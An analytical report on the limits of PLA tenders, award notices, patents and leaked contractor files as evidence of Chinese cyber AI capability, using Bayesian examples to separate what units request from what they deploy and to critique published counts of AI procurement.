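# Limits of leaks, tenders and patents as evidence of Chinese cyber AI capability

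## What are analysts trying to find out, and what documents do they have?

China's armed forces, intelligence service and police all hack foreign computer networks or pay companies to do it, and all have their own networks to protect. Government analysts, scholars, security companies and journalists abroad want to know how much these bodies use artificial intelligence in that work, and how well it performs. The operations are secret, so outsiders can rarely observe them and rely mostly on military notices inviting companies to bid for work, notices naming the winners, patent filings, and internal files leaked from contractors. They use these documents to infer capability, which here means the proven ability to carry out a task under real conditions. Wanting, ordering or designing a tool falls short of that, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating these as the same thing.

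Cyber AI is AI used to attack, defend or spy on computer networks. The term covers routine tools as well as alarming ones. It includes anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. It also includes software that searches a system for backdoors, the hidden entrances an intruder leaves behind, and language models that read a program's code, find a weakness and write the attack that exploits it.

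Models that can do that last job are no longer scarce. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, noted that the US standards agency NIST had identified a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so a Chinese military unit can get a strong one without asking anybody. It is much harder to see from abroad whether the unit has turned that model into a working system, with trained people and the right data.

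### The Chinese bodies concerned

In the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, the Cyberspace Force does most of the hacking. It used to be a department of the Strategic Support Force, a service created in 2015 to combine space and information warfare. On April 19, 2024, the PLA abolished that service and put its parts directly under the Central Military Commission, the top of the military command (Dahm, 2024, *A Disturbance in the Force*). NDU Press (2025) called the move surprising and the first reversal of a military reform of the Xi Jinping era. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Cyberspace Force kept its responsibility for cyber warfare, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance and psychological operations. A new Information Support Force runs the military's own networks,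 and Dahm thinks it may also coordinate their defence. Notices from 2023 and 2025 can therefore come from the same office under different names, and a request for network defence software may come from people who do no hacking.

Outside the military, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the main civilian intelligence service and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the police. Both hire contractors, companies that sell hacking, surveillance or security services to the state. One contractor, i-Soon, worked with at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus, according to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025). It sold them stolen data and platforms for doing their own hacking. So an agency, a company it hires, or both may have a given skill, and a document from one may give a poor idea of what the other can do.

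### From interest to effect

A cyber AI tool goes through roughly six stages before it makes a difference to anyone.

1. Interest. Officials or officers write that such a tool would be useful, or that an opponent's version worries them. Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, did the second when he wrote of "fully automated attack and defense", in an article that Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported.
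2. Request. A unit puts down on paper what it wants and asks suppliers for offers.
3. Contract. The buyer picks a supplier and agrees a price.
4. Delivery. The supplier hands something over and the buyer accepts it.
5. Use by a unit. Operators work with the tool as part of their job, on real networks or in training.
6. Effect against a real opponent. The tool gets an operator into a network that somebody is defending, or keeps out an intruder who is trying to get in.

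A project becomes a capability in the strict sense only when it reaches the sixth stage, or passes a test demanding enough to stand in for it. Projects can fail at any point before then. Nobody outside China knows what share survive each step, but even at a generous 70%, only about one request in four would make it through the four steps from request to effect.

A project can also skip some of the stages. A PLA laboratory that downloads an open-weight model and adapts it in-house doesn't need to publish a request or sign a contract, so it can reach the fifth stage without leaving outsiders any evidence at the second or third. Someone who counts only requests will therefore credit the PLA with some tools it never got and miss others that it has.

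Analysts need documents because an intrusion can succeed with or without AI, and the victim mostly sees the intrusion, not whether AI was used. The Department of Defense describes two Chinese campaigns, Volt Typhoon, which got into American critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which got into several US telecommunications providers. Its account of the PLA's cyber developments does not attribute either campaign to AI. The Pentagon also lists cyber operations among the military uses of AI in which Beijing kept investing in 2024, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported, but this does not show that the investment led to the successful intrusions. Evidence of the stages in between would show whether it did, and analysts look for that evidence in the documents.

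A tool's origin also does not identify its user. In autumn 2026, intruders breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee recounts public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-developed, open-source testing tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can use open-source tools, including people with no connection to the Chinese state.

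### Who writes the documents, for whom and why

A tender, also called a request for proposal (RFP), is a published notice asking companies to bid. It belongs to the second stage. Staff of a military unit write it for potential suppliers, and they have a practical reason to be specific, since companies need details to price a system. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA tenders, think the detail is meant to attract commercial firms that have not sold to the PLA before. That would help explain why an army would publish something so sensitive. In March 2025, for instance, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network of simulated systems on which operators practise attack or defence. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report that the range had to work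 with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" among its functions.

The buyer's side also issues the award notice, after it has chosen a winner. The notice tells bidders how the competition ended. It names the winner, often gives the price, and sometimes lists the losing bidders. It belongs to the third stage and does not show that anything was delivered. Companies have their own reasons for wanting to appear in one, and a small contract may be worth winning for what it leads to. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, point out that a firm that carries out a public contract well can gain access to others that the PLA never advertises, and that registered military suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation.

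Patents fit less neatly into this sequence. Inventors at a military institute, university or company apply to the patent office for exclusive rights over an invention, and if an examiner approves the application, it becomes a grant. Neither an application nor a grant requires proof that the invention is in use. A patent document describes a design, which can come before any request, after a delivery, or without there ever being a customer. In December 2024, a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on a way of training a military language model on several kinds of intelligence, from intercepted signals to satellite imagery. Haver (2025) describes that application in *Artificial Eyes* and makes three separate claims, each based on a different kind of document: the PLA "has demonstrated" interest in generative AI for intelligence work, "has designed" methods and systems,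 and "has likely procured" the technology.

Unlike tenders and patents, leaked files were written by people who expected only insiders to read them. A contractor's employees write to each other to get work done or to complain about it, to managers to account for it, and to customers to sell it. A leak can therefore touch any stage. A contract belongs to the third stage, an acceptance record to the fourth, and a conversation about a tool that keeps breaking to the fifth. A sales presentation may belong to none of them, since its author was trying to win an order. The best-known leak is that of i-Soon's files in 2024. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) quotes the China analyst Dakota Cary, who saw in the leak government requirements driving a competitive market of hackers for hire. Later leaks concern the security company Knownsec and a project called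 Expedition Cloud. In every case somebody let the files out, on purpose or by carelessness, and the reader may never learn who chose them or what is missing.

### Reasoning from paper to capability

Three ideas from statistics help in reading this material.

Selection bias is error that arises when the available documents are not typical of all the documents that exist. Online restaurant reviews, for example, come largely from people who loved or hated their meal, so they are a poor guide to a typical meal there. Similarly, the PLA's public notices leave out its classified purchases, and a leak covers only the company whose files got out.

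A base rate is how common something is in the whole set from which cases are drawn. A cough in January is far more likely to come from a cold than from tuberculosis, because colds are much more common. For a tender, the relevant base rate is the share of comparable requests that end in a working system.

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the pavement is always wet after overnight rain, and street cleaners leave it wet on one dry morning in ten. A wet pavement then has a likelihood ratio of ten in favour of rain.

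Bayes' rule joins the last two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an analyst gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the base rate is the natural source for them. The posterior odds are the odds the analyst should give it afterwards. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain unit has a working AI tool for breaking into networks, which is odds of 1 to 4. The unit then publishes a tender for equipment to go with such a tool. If a unit with the tool would publish a tender like this 30 per cent of the time, and a unit without it 15 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 4, which raises the probability to about 33 per cent, so the tender is useful evidence but the unit still probably doesn't have the tool.

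The ratio depends on both the document and the claim. The same tender might have a ratio of 50 for the claim that the unit wants better hacking tools, because units that don't want them hardly ever publish such a tender. The ratio could be below 1 for the claim that the unit already has a good tool, because units that are satisfied with their tools don't usually try to buy new ones.

Selection bias also limits what analysts can infer from finding nothing. Suppose that only one secret project in twenty leaves a public trace. The probability of finding no trace is then 95 per cent if the project exists and 100 per cent if it doesn't. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95, so an empty search should barely change the odds that the project exists, even if it looks reassuring.

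The numbers are still hard to get. Outsiders do not know what share of PLA software projects enter service, so they start from different priors, and two careful people can read the same notice and reach different beliefs. With the formula, they can at least tell whether they disagree about how often such projects succeed or about what the notice is evidence of.

### What people have argued from these documents

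Analysts have also used tenders in the debate over export controls. In April 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to discuss a package of bills on chips and AI, McFaul and Bresnick argued from PLA tenders that access to advanced American chips would help China's military. Some of the notices specified Chinese models trained on such chips. Others were for the chips themselves, including sixteen Nvidia H100 processors that a PLA laboratory sought in May 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American technology. The disagreement is partly about different stages, since the tenders show requests for American chips, while Huang's claim is about what the PLA would dare to depend on in use. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents cannot show how much the PLA uses the chips.

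Analysts also use the same kind of document in arguments over defence spending. Probasco and colleagues used tenders to recommend that the United States invest in deception and in ways of defeating Chinese sensors, and reform how its forces buy technology. They also took the cyber tenders as further support for warnings that defenders urgently need their own AI.

This evidence also affects the companies and agencies that run networks. In November 2026 the two House committees cited a notice, dated July 10, in which the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range. Their chairmen urged Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. A power company that followed the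 advice would be replacing software partly because of what a military unit had asked to buy.

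## Does a tender or a contract show that a system exists?

A tender is good evidence that a military unit wanted a system but poor evidence that it got one. Even an award notice doesn't show that the supplier delivered something that worked. Reports keep describing requested systems as ones the military already has, even though most people who use these documents would acknowledge the difference if asked.

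The press picked up the House committees' findings on DeepSeek on November 21, 2026, and two outlets reported them differently that day. IANS explained that the cyber range notice described what the military wanted to buy. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) said that the PLA was "actively using" DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models for cyber training, but its next sentence said the military was still looking for servers that could run them. Both stories rest on the same congressional report, so the difference comes entirely from how the outlets retold it.

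### What the PLA asked for

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are much more careful. For their "wish list" study, they collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. None was classified, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers think many of the notices were for trial purchases and suspect that the PLA doesn't expect much from any single one.

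A supplier with a small fee and three months will probably mostly adapt software it already has, or build a prototype. But the small sums don't show that the PLA's ambitions are small, because the public notices would look the same if the PLA bought its best intrusion tools through classified channels.

The 9,000 documents also include more than firm requests for AI systems. Some are disclosures of procurement intent, which come before a tender and announce that a unit plans to buy something later. A purchase counted as AI-related if it might involve AI, if it was for hardware that could support AI, or if it was for collecting, processing or labelling data. That definition suits researchers who want to see what an army is preparing for, but it is too broad for readers who take "AI-related" to mean "an AI system".

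Many of the cyber requests are for routine work. Units wanted systems that detect and block intrusions, tools that display network traffic so that operators can spot anomalies, and AI that finds backdoors. Others wanted software to collect data on network activity and act when it found a weakness. Probasco and colleagues point out that existing security software can already do many of these jobs, at least in part. Some units also wanted to monitor people. One asked for a system to score "personnel" by the number or severity of the dangerous websites they had registered on, such as gambling and loan sites. The researchers couldn't tell whether these personnel were the PLA's own staff.

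Other requests were more ambitious. One unit wanted an "active cyber defense" platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them into decoy systems called honeypots and trace them to their source. It was also supposed to generate plans for operators to choose from, based partly on what an intruder had done before. Another request was for a way to test encryption meant to withstand attack by a quantum computer, and another was for a system to measure quantum software.

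The researchers say they can't be sure the PLA was applying AI in every case. The notices for running and maintaining networks seldom mentioned an AI technique, though the vast majority asked for the collection and analysis of large amounts of data. Where a unit wanted such data for cyber offence or defence, the researchers tended to include the notice. Their choice is defensible, since modern intrusion detection does rely on machine learning, and a unit that gathers huge logs probably intends to automate their analysis. But the study therefore mixes requests for AI with requests for ordinary software, and readers can't separate them because the notices have gone offline and the study doesn't cite them individually.

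The most important limit, which the authors repeat several times, is that the notices don't show whether any request led to a workable system that the PLA adopted. The authors also have no information on how such systems perform in tests or in operations. They conclude that, at a minimum, the PLA is experimenting with AI and building prototypes. This goes slightly beyond what the requests show, because a unit has to receive something before it can experiment with it. The conclusion is still safe, since CSET's companion study found a large number of AI contracts that the PLA had awarded.

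### An old Japanese cipher

Probasco and colleagues draw their boldest inference about cyber from a notice on encryption. A PLA unit wanted AI to stress-test various ciphers and measure their performance, and its notice mentioned Feistel and MISTY. Feistel is a general way of building a cipher, used in many old and current ones, that splits the data into halves and repeatedly scrambles one half using the other. MISTY probably means MISTY1, which Probasco and colleagues describe as a standard that Japan's government used from 2003 through 2013. They think the PLA's interest in it suggests that it wants to read current encrypted traffic and "perhaps also historical collections" it has stored.

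The idea is plausible, since intelligence services keep material that they can't yet read, and a Chinese service would be glad to read ten years of Japanese government messages. But this notice probably doesn't add much to what one would have guessed without it.

MISTY1 is a published design that cryptographers have studied since the 1990s, and KASUMI, a cipher for third-generation mobile phones, derives from it. Anyone assembling ciphers for a general test bench could easily include MISTY1. Measuring performance also suits a test bench better than an archive, since someone who only wants to read old messages has little reason to care how well the cipher performs. The researchers' note on Japanese use cites a list of ciphers that Japanese officials consult when they buy systems. Like other procurement evidence, a cipher's place on such a list doesn't show that many agencies have used it.

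Suppose that a unit targeting old Japanese traffic would mention MISTY in such a notice half the time, and a unit building a general test bench would do so a quarter of the time. These numbers are invented, but they would make the mention only twice as likely under the first explanation, a likelihood ratio of 2. The inference would be stronger if the unit had also asked for equipment to process stored intercepts, or for Camellia, the Japanese cipher that the Japanese government still recommended after 2013. The authors qualify their claim with "suggests" and "perhaps", and anyone who repeats it should keep both words.

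### The cyber range in Anhui

In the Anhui notice of March 2025, the unit called its DeepSeek-linked cyber range a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". McFaul and Bresnick quote "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" from the list of functions. The name describes a place to train people. The attack function could be a tool that trainees learn to use or an automated opponent that they learn to keep out, and the English wording fits both.

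The two authors are careful about what they infer from this notice. They warn that their data offers limited visibility into the PLA's offensive cyber capabilities, and they conclude only that the PLA is "exploring" the use of such models. Soon afterwards, though, they write that their findings "show that the PLA is deploying those models for military use cases". Their findings are mostly requests, which can't show deployment. In their conclusion they are careful again and say that the documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. A hurried reader is likely to remember the claim of deployment, but their case for export controls doesn't depend on it, because a government may want to keep chips from an army that is only trying to buy them.

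A small calculation shows how differently the same notice bears on two claims. All the numbers are invented.

The first claim to test is that the unit wants AI for attack training. If a unit that wants this has a 40 per cent chance of publishing such a notice, and a unit that doesn't has a 1 per cent chance, perhaps because a clerk copied the text from someone else's tender, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.01, or 40. An analyst who initially thought the claim 20 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 10 to 1.

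To assess the claim that the unit already has a working AI attack tool, we can compare units that want one. Suppose 50 per cent of those that already have a working tool publish such a notice, because they need somewhere to train people on it, and 40 per cent of those without one do, because they need somewhere to begin. A unit with a working tool is then 1.25 times as likely to publish the notice as a unit without one. If one in ten of these units had a working tool to start with, the notice raises the probability that this unit has one from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

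| Claim about the unit | Chance of the notice if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants AI for attack training | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 | 20% | about 91% |
| It has a working AI attack tool, given that it wants one | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 10% | about 12% |

Someone could dispute the second row, since units that already have a good tool may be less likely to advertise. In that case the 0.5 and 0.4 should change places, and the ratio would be 0.8. The evidence would then point the other way, but the probability would fall by only four percentage points, to about 8 per cent.

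Tenders may seem to be stronger evidence of capability than they are because they reveal so much about what a unit wants. Before seeing the notice, an analyst might put the chance that the unit wants the tool at 20 per cent, and the chance that it has a working one, if it wants one, at 10 per cent. Assuming that a unit that didn't want the tool wouldn't have it, the overall chance of a working tool is 2 per cent. After the notice, the two figures rise to 91 per cent and 12 per cent, and the overall chance rises to about 11 per cent, more than five times as high. Nearly all of this increase comes from learning what the unit wants, and it can happen only once, because even complete certainty that the unit wants the tool would leave the overall chance at about 12 per cent.

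None of this makes it unlikely that the range exists. Chinese security companies already sell cyber ranges, and DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a competent supplier could probably meet the notice's stated requirements. But a range with a language model attached is far from proof of an ability to break into defended networks. A later maintenance contract would be strong evidence that the range was delivered, because a unit would be unlikely to pay to maintain something it never received. It would not show whether anyone had learned to attack a real network there.

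The House committees' notice of July 10 contains the same two phrases, according to IANS. It may be for a second range or a later notice for the first. If a unit advertises again because no suitable bidder came forward, the second notice is evidence that the first attempt failed, and it would be wrong to count each notice as a separate range.

### What an award adds

An award notice is better evidence than a tender because it shows that a named company has promised to do the work. In 2022 Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, won a 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a unit in Guangdong that now belongs to the Cyberspace Force. Sitonholy was then an official Nvidia partner, so it was well placed to deliver, but The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that the records don't show whether it did. In 2024 the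 US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American-origin items to support the PLA's modernisation. This evidence from outside the procurement records makes it more likely that the company supplied something to the PLA, but it doesn't establish whether the Guangdong unit received the accelerators.

Award notices can also lead readers to underestimate what a unit is buying. The Wire China describes a contract for building work that a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded in late 2022. The contractor also had to supply four Nvidia workstations, which a search of contract titles for AI equipment would have missed.

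Much can remain unknown after an award, as the case of Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology shows. The company has 266 employees and is based in Taiyuan, Shanxi. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek, and that 100 Trust had one of the biggest. The company is eligible for classified projects, and its machines run mainly on Huawei processors.

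Cheung and Lau write that 100 Trust's defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, are all for AI hardware. The supplier's job in a "DeepSeek contract" may therefore have been to provide servers that can run the model, though readers are likely to take the phrase to mean software. Even if those servers arrived on time and worked perfectly, military units might still have no useful AI tool.

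On February 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Force's procurement department published a notice banning 100 Trust from procurement across all military branches for one year because it had submitted falsified materials in a bidding process. The ban also covered the company's legal representative and the agent who had handled the bid. Sun (2026) reports this in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, an article in The Diplomat that the website QOSHE reposted.

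There is no public evidence that the bid the company faked was the one for the PLA's big DeepSeek contract. Sun mentions the company's big AI contracts and its faked bids in a single sentence, which could suggest a connection, but doesn't identify the bid or specify what the company falsified. Bidders can lie about their technology, but also about past contracts, staff qualifications or their accounts. Sun suspects that the company overstated its abilities in a market where demand has outrun supply, which is plausible as a guess about motive.

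The ban is a reason to distrust what 100 Trust writes in its bids, and perhaps what similar companies write in theirs, but it doesn't show that anything the company delivered was faulty. Sun treats the penalty as evidence of a gap between what the PLA wants and what suppliers can provide, but other penalties make that doubtful. Researchers at Natto Thoughts, a group that studies Chinese hacking, found at least 21 enforcement actions against Chinese cybersecurity companies between 2021 and 2026, six of them by the Cyberspace Force. According to SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*, these concerned misconduct in bidding rather than product failures. TopSec, which helped create China's firewall market, received a lifetime ban in January 2026 after an investigation that began with collusive bidding on an army contract. The ban is no reason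 to doubt that its firewalls exist. Natto Thoughts thinks the military still depends heavily on these companies and is trying to clean up its procurement.

The penalties do weaken one inference from award notices, which is that the winner must have been good because it beat its rivals. Some of those rivals may not have been trying to win. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese universities given military procurement ban for rigging bidding process* reports that in January 2025 the Cyberspace Force banned two universities in Chengdu from its procurement. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025) reports that in November the PLA suspended four more from procurement in its Central Theater Command for coordinating bids on two research projects, one of which was an algorithm for finding connections in data.

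The experts who evaluate bids can also be corrupt or careless, which makes an award weaker evidence of the winner's technical merit. The Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, took action against 116 suppliers and 74 evaluators in a single week, according to the South China Morning Post's *PLA Rocket Force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation*. Some of the evaluators may not have been corrupt, since the earliest case on record involved "errors in the project review". Outsiders don't know how many awards were affected, because they see only the cases that the PLA punished publicly.

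### What sellers claim

Companies also describe their work on product pages and at trade fairs, and analysts use these descriptions to supply details missing from award notices. In a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, Haver warned that anyone who develops or sells such tools probably has an incentive to exaggerate how well they work and play down their faults. Haver did not try to check technical claims from the PLA or the defence industry.

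Even Haver, who gave this advice, finds it hard to follow. Haver judges that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, and bases this on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with one for analysing open sources. The contractor probably did supply something, since inventing a military customer would risk trouble with the PLA. Exaggerating how good the model is, or how much the PLA uses it, would be far less risky.

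Researchers can have the same incentive. Sun cites a team at Xi'an Technological University whose DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The team itself estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. The comparison covers only speed and doesn't show whether the assessments were any good.

Evaluations by Chinese defence research institutes can provide evidence about performance that a tender can't. Cheung and Lau found some that complained of DeepSeek's uneven response times in battlefield uses and of results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. The tests had also been too small to give statistical confidence. These complaints are more believable than a product page because the institutes had less to gain by making them, unless they were arguing for a rival system. But they concern a different task from hacking, and models have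 improved since, so they are weak evidence of how well a PLA unit could use a current model to find weaknesses in software.

### What the documents do establish

Tenders and awards are useful evidence because they require a commitment of resources. An officer can praise AI in a military newspaper with little effort, whereas writing a detailed specification takes staff time, and an award commits money that the unit could have spent on something else. When several units pay for similar things over two or three years, that is solid evidence of their priorities. Probasco and colleagues have good reason to infer from the notices that the PLA wants AI for both cyber offence and defence. A sceptic has to concede that this is worth knowing, and that foreign governments would pay a good deal to learn it if it weren't public.

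Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had seen, but its own review of procurement notices and patents found that PLA affiliates wanted Huawei's AI chips and were using them.

In the surveillance part of the wish list, units asked for cameras with an error rate below one in ten million. That figure is a target, and a reader who reports it as what the PLA's cameras can do makes the same mistake as ChinaTechNews.com. But the details of a specification can also justify less scepticism. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the requirements for base security systems were strikingly similar from one notice to the next. The units may have shared a template, or they may all have been describing products already on sale. If a product is already on sale, the tender will probably end in a working system, because the supplier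 only has to install it.

The same goes for much of the routine cyber work. Many companies sell intrusion detection, so a unit that asks for it can probably get it. An October 2024 notice described by IANS called for Zhipu's models to run on a military office network. Putting an existing model on a server is an ordinary job, and there is little reason to think the PLA couldn't get it done. A tender for software that plans and carries out its own attacks against a live defence is much more likely to fail. Because the chance of success varies with the task, an analyst who applies a low average to every PLA tender will underrate the PLA at simple tasks, which may matter a good deal to how well it defends its networks.

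Repeat awards are more informative than single ones, because dissatisfied customers tend not to come back. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* recounts that in January 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs", networks that would direct weapons in a battle at sea. Six days later the military announced that the university had won a contract to build one. It was the university's seventh public defence contract for AI-related systems since the start of 2023, and it won seven more before the end of 2024. If one buyer had awarded all fourteen, it would be fair to infer that the early ones had gone reasonably well. But the PLA has many buying units, and each may have been trying the university for the first time. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that only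 338 of the 1,560 winners in the CSET award data had won more than once.

A large group of small trial projects can also be likely to produce at least one success, even if each project will probably fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the PLA pays for twenty cheap prototypes and each has a 10 per cent chance of turning into something useful. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. An analyst could then be fairly confident that at least one had worked without knowing which. However, that estimate may be too high, because the projects may not be independent. If all twenty need the same scarce resource, such as good data from real intrusions, they may well all fail together.

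## Can tenders be counted to measure how far AI has been adopted?

The counts published so far don't measure adoption. Several teams have counted the PLA's AI purchases, but their results can't be compared directly, even though all are reported as a number of notices or a percentage. Each team used its own definition of AI, set of documents and denominator, and those choices can easily change the result tenfold.

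### What each count contains

The earliest of these counts is in *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 Chinese military procurement records from March 30 to December 1, 2020, but calculated their percentage from only the 18,354 public awards of equipment contracts, which covered everything from toilet seats to combat drones. They judged that 343 of these, or 1.9 per cent, had to do with AI or autonomy. The figure is therefore a share of public equipment awards alone, in a year when few people had used a language model.

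State-owned defence companies, theater commands and military research bodies awarded most of the contracts. The PLA's fighting services awarded only 3,726. About one in twenty of the services' contracts involved AI, so the same study supports a figure of 2 per cent or 5 per cent, depending on whose purchases are counted.

The paper also estimates that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, by applying AI's 1.9 per cent share of contracts to the PLA's annual equipment spending of about $86 billion. This works only if an AI contract costs about as much as the average equipment purchase. The AI contracts that listed a price averaged $240,000, and at that price all 343 would come to about $82 million. The paper calls its estimate a floor because it leaves out research spending and the costliest projects are probably secret. True spending may well be higher, but the calculation doesn't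 establish a floor, since AI's share of the money could be far below its share of the contracts.

Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) counts 1,617 procurement announcements since 2020 with 智能 or 智慧, which mean roughly "smart" or "intelligent", in the headline. Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese organisations, holds more than 850,000 military procurement records, so the matches make up about 0.19 per cent of them, a tenth of the CSET figure. Datenna doesn't calculate that percentage, and it should be treated with caution. A headline search for these two words would miss a notice for "an algorithm to detect malicious code" and include one for a smart door lock. Some of the purchases Datenna describes are for "smart" facilities and for guarding People's Armed Police bases. The report doesn't mention anyone checking the matches by hand.

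The two newer CSET studies cover 2023 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues collected 9,000 requests, and McFaul and colleagues counted 2,857 award notices using the same broad definition of "AI-related". Per year, the requests outnumber Datenna's matches by about fifteen to one. Datenna's study covers an overlapping period, so the difference cannot mean that the PLA's interest grew fifteenfold.

| Study | What it counted | How it chose them | Period | Result |
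|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Public equipment awards | 14 keywords, then a check by hand | April–November 2020 | 343 of 18,354 (1.9%) |
| Datenna | Procurement announcements | Two words in the headline | 2020–2025 | 1,617, from a database of over 850,000 (0.19%) |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests, including notices of intent | Keyword lists and a language model | 2023–2024 | Over 9,000, with no total to divide by |
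| McFaul and colleagues | Award notices | Keyword lists and a language model | 2023–2024 | 2,857, with no total to divide by |

The 2,857 awards are about a third as many as the 9,000 requests, but this ratio isn't the share of the PLA's AI requests that led to a contract. A single purchase can produce a notice of intent and then a tender, so the 9,000 probably include some purchases twice. The awards include sole-source deals, which may never have had a public tender, and a batch of contracts from early 2023 is missing. Requests from late 2024 may have led to awards only in 2025. Calculating the real share would require matching each request to its award, and neither study reports doing so.

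### How many notices are there in total?

The published totals are inconsistent. Cheung and Lau write that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices every day. Datenna's database, which covers more than five years, averages roughly 400 records a day, and the CSET collection from 2020 averages about 270.

Cheung and Lau give no source for the 25,000, and no published explanation for the gap has turned up. The platform may carry many small orders that the others never collected. The figure could also be the number of notices open at one time, or a monthly figure misread as a daily one, since 25,000 a month would be about 800 a day. These are guesses, and it is safer not to use the figure until the gap is explained.

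Military AI's share of tenders depends heavily on the estimate of total notices. If the platform posted notices at the 2020 rate, CSET's 9,000 requests would be about 4.6 per cent of everything posted in those two years. At Datenna's rate they would be about 3 per cent, and at Jamestown's 0.05 per cent. A writer could therefore use the same 9,000 notices to present military AI as either widespread or negligible. Cheung and Lau themselves use the 25,000 figure to show that notices for military AI are relatively few, so their conclusion depends on the accuracy of that figure.

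### Why a good filter can give a bad count

Even with an agreed total, researchers have to pick out the notices about AI, and 850,000 are too many to read by hand, so they filter them with keywords, a language model or both. When AI notices are rare, even a filter that makes few mistakes can produce a count made up mostly of notices that aren't about AI.

Suppose that 1 per cent of 850,000 notices, or 8,500, are truly about AI, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 841,500. The 850,000 is a real figure, but the percentages are assumed.

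True hits: 8,500 × 0.95 = 8,075

False hits: 841,500 × 0.02 = 16,830

Share of hits that are right: 8,075 ÷ 24,905 ≈ 32 per cent

The raw count would be nearly 25,000 AI notices, almost three times the true number. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion for a single notice. The prior odds that it is about AI are 1 to 99, and the filter's likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.02, or 47.5. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but the posterior odds are still only 47.5 to 99, so a flagged notice is probably a false alarm.

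False alarms can also make growth look smaller than it is. If the true share of AI notices rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the same filter would flag about 56,500 notices. That count would be only a little more than double the earlier one, although real AI buying had grown fivefold.

Reading the flagged notices solves most of this problem. In the example, a reviewer who read all 24,905 would discard the false hits and be left with 8,075, which is 5 per cent below the true number. Fedasiuk and colleagues did this on a smaller scale. Their 14 keywords matched 523 contracts, and they removed 180 of these, about a third, after checking them. "Learning" had matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" had matched ordinary factory machinery. Without that check, their figure would have been 2.8 per cent instead of 1.9.

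If there are too many hits to read, researchers can check a random sample. Checking 500 of the 24,905 would show what share were correctly flagged, to within about four percentage points, and the researchers could scale the count down accordingly. Missed notices are much harder to find. The filter in the example misses 425 AI notices, which are mixed in with 825,000 unrelated ones. A random sample of 500 from the notices it rejected would most likely contain none of the 425, so the reviewer would learn very little about how many the filter missed.

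The newer CSET studies combine automated sorting with human review. For the award notices, McFaul and colleagues first searched for terms such as "algorithm" and "anomaly detection". They then sorted the matching notices by the words in their titles, and separately used one of OpenAI's smaller models to judge whether each purchase fitted their definition. If the two methods agreed, the researchers accepted the result; otherwise, a person read the notice. This catches mistakes made by only one method, but nobody checks the notices that both methods get wrong.

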